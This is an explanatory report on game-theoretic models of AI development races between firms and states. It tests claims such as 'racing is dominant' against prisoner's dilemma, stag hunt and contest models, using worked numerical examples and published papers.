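# Do formal models of research races support the AI arms-race argument?

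## The informal argument, and what a model has to supply

The AI arms-race argument is that competition pushes developers of advanced AI to build faster than any of them thinks safe. On this account, each developer would slow down if the others did, but none is willing to slow down alone, so all of them continue towards a danger that none wants. In some versions the developers are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in others they are states, chiefly the United States and China. The danger ranges from large-scale cyberattacks to the loss of human control over AI systems.

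Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to check the argument. Since the late 1970s, economists have modelled races to develop a new technology. Two 2026 models by Fudenberg and Koh add a disaster that would strike every racer at once. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms watch each other and can stop for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the two firms can slow down and speed up again.

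### The argument as its users put it

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, both gave a version of the argument at Davos in January 2026. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis suggests that a slightly slower pace might be good for society and adds that it "would require some coordination". Amodei says he would also like more time but cannot slow down, because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace and it is very hard to reach "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". When asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis said "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

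Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* opens with Amodei's remark to illustrate why rival firms find coordination hard, but in Davos he was speaking about states. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the remaining contest would be one "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

By the autumn he was also writing about rivalry between firms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks more acute. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to every leading company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part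 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted to slow down, but called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thought authoritarian states must not develop the technology first.

Members of the US government use the same reasoning to reject a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump on the stakes: "Whoever wins AI, wins."

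The argument is older than these statements. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), treated safety as a collective action problem in which competition tempts each company to spend too little on it. Fudenberg and Koh list that paper among the analyses of AI competition that develop no formal model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where a comfortable American lead over China provides the time for safety.

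### Five claims

These statements run together five claims that need separate tests.

1. Racing is each developer's best reply, whatever the others do.
2. Racing is the only equilibrium, that is, the only stable combination of plans.
3. Racing carries development past the point that all the developers would choose together.
4. More developers, and closer contests, make it worse.
5. No agreement to slow down can hold without outside enforcement.

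Hardly anyone quoted above asserts claim 1. Bessent's reason for racing is that China will race, which leaves open what would be best if China stopped. Hassabis's "I think so" addresses the case in which the others stop, and there he would stop too. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm prefers to continue regardless of its rival when the risk is low relative to the profit from further development. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops, so the firms face a coordination problem. Transformer and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) both describe the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, but the executives at Davos had described the coordination problem. What executives say in public is weak evidence of what they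 would do, however. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, points to a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite.

If claim 1 is true and everyone chooses once, claim 2 follows, since nobody has a reason to do anything but race. If claim 1 is false, racing may still be an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria, and claim 2 needs a separate argument.

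Claim 3 requires a baseline, which is what the developers would choose together. That choice serves them best as a group, but the public might want them to stop much earlier. Even a firm with no rival would develop a profitable and dangerous technology up to some point, so only development beyond the joint choice counts as damage done by the race.

On claim 4, Hassabis worried at Davos that work on AI will be fragmented, with "different projects and people" racing each other, which makes technical safety much harder. Aschenbrenner's point about a comfortable lead concerns how close rivals are rather than how many there are, since a leader may have ten distant rivals or a single close one. Amodei says in his November essay that competition can also raise standards, because a company known for responsible practices attracts recruits and rivals then copy those practices. He concedes that this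 works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The commentator thezvi emphasizes this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company that races in order to set an example induces others to race as well.

Claim 5 has the widest support among the people involved. According to Fortune (2026), experts say that no single company can credibly slow down on its own, and the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that verifies a slowdown and holds all of them to the same rules. Amodei favours regulation because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes this passage and attacks it as a gift to established firms. But verification, which lets rivals detect a breach, is different from enforcement, which penalizes one. An agreement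 might hold on verification alone if each side can see a breach and respond to it. Felstead (2026) points out that antitrust law might even forbid the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic floated in June 2026.

### Why economists ask for microfoundations

A microfoundation derives a claim about a group from the choices, information and payoffs of each actor in it. Here the claim is that there will be a race.

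Demand for such derivations grew strong in macroeconomics in the 1970s. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some governments assumed they could get less of one by accepting more of the other. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such a pattern lasts only as long as the policy in place when it was observed. Once a government tries to exploit the pattern, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the pattern shifts. To predict the effect of a new policy, an economist has to start with what people want and how they form expectations, then work out what they will do under the new rules.

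Proposals to slow AI down raise the same difficulty. Firms have raced so far under one set of rules, and their past behavior alone cannot show whether they would keep racing under different ones. Embedded evaluators would change what rivals know about one another, export controls would change how far apart they are, and regulation would change what they stand to lose by racing.

### What a model has to specify

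A modeller has to state who the actors are, what each can do, in what order they move, what they know when they move, and what every outcome is worth to them. The modeller also has to choose a solution concept, the rule that determines which combinations of plans count as predictions. The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh differ in these choices.

| | Informal argument | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
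|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Firms, states or both | Two identical firms | Two firms with the same profit formula, possibly at different levels of capability |
| Actions | Slow down or press on | Continue at full speed or stop for good | Any speed from zero to the maximum |
| Timing | Unstated | Continuous; a firm may stop at any moment | Continuous; a firm may change speed at any moment |
| Information | Unstated | Each firm sees a stop at once; an extension adds a random delay | Each firm sees the other's capability at once; an extension adds a fixed delay |
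| Payoffs | The leader gains, disaster hurts all | Profit rises with own technology and falls with the rival's; disaster ends all profit | The same, but the danger depends on how far capability has outrun safety |
| Solution concept | None | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Mainly Markov perfect equilibrium |

An invented example shows how much the payoffs matter. Lab A is considering halting its work, and lab B is its only rival. According to the informal argument, B would keep going, so A will never halt. Suppose each lab receives 6 if both stop and 2 if both race. If only one races, it receives 4, because it wins the market but may cause a disaster, and the other receives 0.

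Suppose first that A moves and B sees what A did before choosing. If A stops, B gets 6 by stopping and 4 by racing, so it stops too. If A races, B gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping, so it races. A can foresee both replies, so it stops. Now suppose that neither lab can see the other's choice. Stopping is still best for a lab that expects the other to stop, but racing is best for a lab that expects the other to race, so the game can end with both stopping or both racing. Finally, suppose the payoff from racing alone is 8 instead of 4. Each lab now does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, whether or not B can see A's choice. A lab might fear in all three cases that "if we stop, they will press on", but the fear is well founded in only some of them.

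### Equilibrium, and what it predicts

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no actor gains by changing only its own strategy. In the example with hidden choices and a payoff of 4 for racing alone, "both stop" is a Nash equilibrium, because switching to racing would lower a lab's payoff from 6 to 4. "Both race" is another, because switching to stopping would lower a lab's payoff from 2 to 0.

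Some Nash equilibria depend on empty threats. In the earlier version where B sees A's choice, B could announce that it will race no matter what. If A believes this, A's best choice is to race, and B's plan is a best reply to that, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if A did stop, B would get 4 instead of 6 by carrying out its threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one after every possible history, including those the plans never produce. This requirement rules out B's threat and leaves "both stop" as the only equilibrium outcome.

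A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety work can handle so far. "Race if behind" is a Markov strategy, but "keep to a safe pace until the rival breaks it once, then race forever" is not, because a firm's choice in the same state would depend on whether its rival had broken the pace before. A modeller who looks only at Markov equilibria therefore excludes agreements that rely on responding to past breaches. Fudenberg and Koh also examine the wider class of subgame-perfect equilibria and show how the threat of future racing can support restraint now.

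A proof that an equilibrium exists shows that a pattern of behavior would sustain itself once everyone expected it, but not that anyone will expect it. With hidden choices and a payoff of 4, a lab that gives its rival an even chance of stopping expects 3 whether it stops or races. It will stop if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to stop than that, and race if it thinks its rival is slightly less likely to, but the payoffs don't determine which it believes. The same problem arises in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where both racing and "pacing" (advancing capability no faster than safety work) are Markov perfect equilibria at intermediate levels of risk. Claim 2 fails there, but it would be just as wrong to conclude that the firms will pace.

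Results that hold in every equilibrium support firmer predictions. *Racing to Ruin* shows that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology does not pass a certain threshold in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Even this result assumes that both firms are rational and that each knows the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then examine what happens when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop.

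### The hazard rate

Both models measure danger by a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant at λ, the chance of surviving to time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance over ten years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 1.05 per cent a year.

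A model also needs an assumption about how that rate responds to a halt. Suppose all developers stop after five of the ten years. In *Racing to Ruin* the danger comes from developing the technology, so stopping ends it, and the ten-year risk falls from 10 to about 5.1 per cent. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the danger comes from systems that already exceed the safety threshold, and it persists during a pause until safety work catches up. If the hazard rate falls linearly to zero over the second five years, the ten-year risk is about 7.6 per cent.

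For a firm that cares only about profit, the hazard rate acts like an addition to the interest rate. A firm that discounts next year's profit by 5 per cent and faces a hazard of 1 per cent values future profit roughly as it would with a 6 per cent discount rate and no hazard.

### Whether models only restate their assumptions

A sceptic may object that a model's conclusions simply follow from its author's assumptions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low and only pacing is when it is high, so an author can get either answer by choosing the size of the hazard. The objection is correct as a point about evidence, because a derivation can't establish how large the hazard is, and Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate.

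But the informal argument depends on the same quantities without stating them. Writing them down shows which one determines the conclusion, as when the change from 4 to 8 turned a halt into a race. Some consequences are also hard to see in advance. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make restraint harder, when one would expect it to become easier. Faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

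In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival is standing still gains from further development as long as its profits grow by a larger percentage each year than the hazard rate. With Hubinger's figure, the hazard is 1.05 per cent a year, so another year of development has to raise profits by only a little more than 1 per cent. A firm in this model would therefore accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction, which many people would call intolerable, for a modest gain, even with no competitor moving. It would do so because it counts a disaster only as the loss of its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took any of the wider losses into account.

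## Which two-by-two game describes the choice to race

The simplest formal version of the arms-race argument is a two-by-two game, in which two players each choose to restrain or race without seeing the other's choice. If the players are in the same position, four payoffs describe the game, each with a standard letter. Each player gets R (the reward) if both restrain and P (the punishment) if both race. If only one races, that player gets T (the temptation) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff).

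According to *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theoretic benchmark of AI safety risks, there are 144 strategically distinct two-by-two games, of which 12 are symmetric. The symmetric games differ only in the order of their four payoffs. Five of them matter for the choice to race.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibrium | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
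| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both restrain, or both race | 3, but only if both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races, the other restrains | 5, for a pact in which both restrain |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race | 1 and 2 |
| Harmony | R highest, S > P | Both restrain | None |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. It is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and swerving is embarrassing but a collision is worse. In the earlier example, labs A and B were in a stag hunt when the payoff from racing alone was 4, and in a prisoner's dilemma when it was 8.

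Racing is a player's best choice whatever the other does only in the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock. In Deadlock, both players also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so an agreement to hold back would not benefit them and claim 3 fails. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses Deadlock for each round of its race, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Mutual restraint becomes better for the players jointly in that race only because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything, and only once that risk can exceed about 13 per cent. A two-player game cannot test the part of claim 4 that concerns the number of developers.

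In these terms, Bessent's reason for racing amounts to P > S, which holds in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Deadlock. Hassabis's answer at Davos amounts to R > T, which holds only in the stag hunt and Harmony.

### The same story in three games

A small change can turn one game into another, as an example invented for this report shows. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. If both hold back, they share the prize safely and get 0.5 each. If only one races, it wins the whole prize unless there is a disaster, which has probability *q* and gives each developer a payoff of −1. The racer therefore expects (1 − *q*) − *q*, and its rival expects −*q*. If both race, the probability of disaster is *q′*, and each has an even chance of the prize if there is no disaster, so each expects (1 − *q′*)/2 − *q′*.

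| | *q* = 0.1, *q′* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.4, *q′* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1, *q′* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race alone (T) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Restrain alone (S) | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Both race (P) | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

The columns differ only in their estimates of danger. Racing is the better choice against a rival that restrains if *q* is below 0.25, and against a rival that races if *q′* is below (1 + 2*q*)/3. Someone who calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma is therefore making two claims about risk, usually without giving a figure for either.

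The game is chicken only if the second racer adds a great deal of danger. When *q* is 0.1, *q′* has to exceed 0.4, and if the second racer adds no danger, chicken can't arise. Besides the two equilibria with one racer, this chicken game has a third in which each developer races with probability one half. Both then race a quarter of the time, although each would have held back if it had known the other was racing.

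If both risks are high enough, for example *q* = 0.4 and *q′* = 0.7, the game is Harmony, and each developer holds back regardless of what the other does. Grace (2022) objects in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people overlook this case because they picture coordination as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. She points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone gains by eating it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast in AI is not clearly good, "even selfishly".

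### How bad a disaster has to be

As early as 2018, *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a prize essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, used perceptions of benefit and harm to determine which two-by-two game two rival powers are playing. Later authors have tried to find the point where one game turns into another.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the simplest answer. It sets the value of mutual restraint at zero and assumes that the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, settles the future for everyone. A lone builder then gains only if the chance of winning times its value exceeds the chance of doom times its harm. Once the chance of doom is too high for that, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if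 it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The result depends entirely on the ratio, and people in charge may judge it differently from the post's author. A commenter objects that for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Someone who believed that would value winning far more, and for that person the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma at much greater risks.

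*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses either a baseline programme or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for people on most economic and military tasks. The winner gets a payoff of *A* and the other country gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, its chance of winning rises from one half to 1 − *x*, where *x* is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives.

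Accelerating alone thus adds (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) to a country's expected prize, at a cost of *c*. If the gain exceeds the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost exceeds the gain, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration, which makes the game a stag hunt. If, for illustration, A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so any cost above 16 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. The gain is always less than half of A − B, so a cost of that size is always enough to make the game a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues name only one of the two cases in their report's title, and they don't estimate A, B, *c* or *x* to show which case applies.

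Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country already creates the full danger. A country whose rival is accelerating therefore always accelerates too, because doing so improves its odds and adds no danger. This rules out both chicken and Harmony. If the second country's acceleration added enough danger to outweigh the gain of 16 in the example, a country would do better to hold back while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this change among possible extensions. Restraint in their model is also milder than a pause, because the baseline programme still produces AGI, without any catastrophic risk.

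Another version of the model lets the countries earn returns before AGI arrives. If a country earns more in that period from the baseline programme than from being the only one to accelerate, restraint can be an equilibrium even where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, the baseline's advantage per round need only exceed one-ninth of the net gain from accelerating. But a country that accelerates may well have better products to sell before AGI arrives, in which case the interim returns favour racing too. Threats of future acceleration can also support restraint when the countries choose again in every round.

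*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND publication, also models the United States and China. Root begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Since he assumes this game, the result can't show that the two countries are actually in a prisoner's dilemma. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each intensifies the competition. Repeated play therefore works against cooperation in his model, whereas it could help in Abraham and colleagues' model. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, so here too the outcome depends on a danger that both countries share.

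### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a disaster must be for pausing to serve each state's own interest. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. Winning the race safely is worth 1 and losing it safely is worth 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. A loss of control does *C* of harm to each state. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

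For evenly matched states, the formulas from Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for *C*. Below the lower threshold, racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between the thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. Above the upper threshold, each state pauses whatever its rival does, and the game is Harmony. The table gives the thresholds for the three settings they illustrate, where σ measures how much the winner depends on chance.

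| Setting | Mutual pause is an equilibrium if *C* exceeds | Pausing is always best if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Even in the least favourable of these settings, a mutual pause is an equilibrium once losing control is about 1.59 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Anyone who equates losing control with extinction would probably put *C* far above that. But the threshold also depends on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers whose answers vary widely. At a risk of 5 per cent, the threshold rises to 2.93.

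The game changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win nine times in ten if both states took the same care, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. For values of *C* between about 1 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion. It supports the fear that a responsible frontrunner will be overtaken, though the frontrunner still prefers to pause.

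Several features of the model favour the moratorium. A state that pauses runs no risk of causing a disaster and can still win, so when both pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. This makes a joint pause closer to a slow and perfectly safe race than to a ban. The same 15 per cent sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, although the two need not move together. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins. The thresholds fall as σ grows because a larger σ makes cutting corners less useful.

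They base their case that governments are moving towards the Trust region on open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023. This evidence may show that the perceived harm of losing control has risen, but it can't show that it has passed a threshold measured against the value of geopolitical victory. Bessent's refusal to pause suggests that at least one government doesn't yet act as if it has. In a plain-language summary, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven), the group says that whether the conditions now hold is a separate question.

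### How much trust a stag hunt needs

If the race is a stag hunt, claims 1 and 2 are false, but both sides racing and both sides holding back are still equilibria. Each side will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this confidence is within reach for the United States and China. They grant the premises of those who want to race, namely that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first. On those premises, they argue, a race invites war, loss of control and, in America, a concentration of power that democracy might not survive. Both states would therefore rather abstain together. Their payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race, with 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for its rival. (Read in the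 usual way, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that restrains alone, which would make restraint dominant and contradicts their text.)

Katzke and Futerman choose these numbers to illustrate the stag hunt and don't derive them. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *r*, its expected payoff is 10*r* from holding back and 1 + *r* from racing, so it holds back whenever *r* is above one-ninth. This low threshold is the basis for their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the game would still be a stag hunt, but each state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back.

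They are right that the required confidence falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. But it also rises with the loss from restraining alone, and they say themselves that a state considers being at an adversary's mercy a worst-case outcome. If the payoff for restraining alone is −50 instead of 0, the required confidence rises from 11 to 86 per cent.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples supports the same conclusion. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States will build superintelligence. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risks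 of war and domestic tyranny, and including them would lower the 90 per cent threshold.

Claim 5 is weaker in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side wants to break a treaty that it expects the other to keep. As *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues, such a treaty needs verification and assurance but, strictly speaking, not enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that a rival could easily observe. But if the loss from being the only side to hold back is severe, inspections would have to leave very little doubt that the other side is complying.

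### What the table leaves out

All four analyses concern states. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct what their companies do, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a national decision emerges from many smaller contests, including elections. These thresholds don't apply directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose gains and losses differ from those of states.

A game with two actions also has no option to slow down a little. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, in which a state continues development but puts more effort into safety. Other models let safety vary continuously.

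The order of moves also matters. As with labs A and B earlier, a visible first move leads both developers to hold back in a stag hunt but doesn't change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the developer that moves first races and the other holds back to avoid the worst outcome, so moving first and visibly is an advantage.

A two-by-two game also uses a fixed number for T, but the value of racing alone depends on how long the developer stays alone. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma column accrue evenly over a year, and each developer plans to hold back until it sees the other racing. A developer that breaks away earns at a rate of 0.8 until its rival reacts and 0.2 afterward, compared with 0.5 all year if it holds back. By this rough estimate, a developer gains by breaking away only if its rival needs more than six months to notice and respond.

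## One-shot contests that trade safety for speed

In a contest model, each developer chooses how much caution to trade for speed, not just whether to race or hold back. Any number of developers can take part, so these models can test the part of claim 4 that a two-player game leaves out. As before, each developer chooses once, without seeing the others' choices.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, presents an early model of this kind. Several later papers cite or extend it.

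### Capability minus safety

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Going from no precautions to total safety therefore lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability would.

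After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity towards rivals, which is the same for all teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

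The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats one that takes every precaution, however capable the safer team is. If μ is 10, taking every precaution sets a team back by only a tenth of the maximum capability, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with about that probability, so its payoff is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays if

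*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, because only the runner-up is close enough to threaten the leader.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. At that safety level, the runner-up gets 0.2 from letting the leader win and no more than 0.2 from overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose total safety and still win, so there is no risk of disaster. With no lead, the winner takes no precautions unless enmity is zero.

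The formula gives the safest of several Nash equilibria. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, suppose the runner-up takes no precautions. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. This is also an equilibrium, because neither team gains by changing its choice alone. Taking no precautions is a poor choice for the runner-up, since a safety level of 0.2 would never leave it worse off and would leave it better off if the leader were more cautious than expected. But a leader that feared a reckless rival would have to cut its safety below the level the formula gives.

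Claim 3 holds in this example. If both teams took all precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.4 and 0.2. However, Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the difference between scores matters, so if every team takes more care, the same team wins and nobody loses anything by the delay. Real developers would lose revenue by waiting. Teams in this model also cannot give up, as a laggard in a patent race can, and one of them always builds the AI.

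### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In the private-information case, a team knows only its own capability. In the no-information case, it doesn't know even that. They think the no-information case is close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

In the no-information case, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, the difference between *s* and (1 − *e*)*s*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams, so the cost is ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

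*s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1.

With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. They seldom win, so they seldom suffer the consequences of their own carelessness, and skimping on safety is their best hope of winning.

The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from these formulas when enmity is 0.5.

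| Teams | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Higher enmity makes winning more valuable relative to safety. With two teams and μ at 2, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 23 to 42 per cent when capabilities are public, and from 19 to 33 per cent when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out would correspond to low enmity between their firms, and his wariness of authoritarian states would correspond to high enmity between the countries.

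Extra teams usually add danger, but the reason depends on what the teams know. With no information, each team is less likely to win when there are more of them, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it. With public information, extra teams narrow the average gap between the top two, which is μ/(*n* + 1), so the leader has to give up more safety to stay ahead. With private information, extra teams lead each team to take more risk at a given capability, but they also make the winner less likely to be a weak, reckless team. When μ is 4, the second effect is slightly larger, and going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. The model therefore supports claim 4, except in some cases where information is private.

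Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the no-information case is always the safest. Teams that know they are almost level cut their precautions sharply, and teams that know they are far apart can't offset this because they can't be more than totally safe. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has to choose one safety level for every possibility, and if μ is large enough it chooses total safety.

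Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and μ. With private information, a reckless team wins only if every team is weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ^*n*. With public information, the danger comes from a close race between the top two teams, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. Secrecy about capabilities is therefore safer when μ is large. When both μ and enmity are low, openness can be safer, as in the table's first row. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust.

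This result concerns knowledge of capabilities, which later models cover in more detail. It doesn't count against inspecting rivals' precautions, because no team in the model learns another's safety level in time to act on it. In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) are more guarded and draw lessons for policy only if the results persist in more realistic models.

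The rule for winning also contributes to the danger. When capabilities are public, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win, so two equally capable teams undercut each other on safety until neither takes any precautions. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argues that unrealistic assumptions produce the safety race in a simple two-player model. If a small cut in safety only slightly improved a team's odds, equally capable teams could stop cutting well before they had no precautions left. In the no-information case, for example, two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5 take all precautions even though their chances of winning are equal.

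### A windfall clause

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise AI firms make in advance to give away a large part of any extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues and finds that it works like a reduction in enmity.

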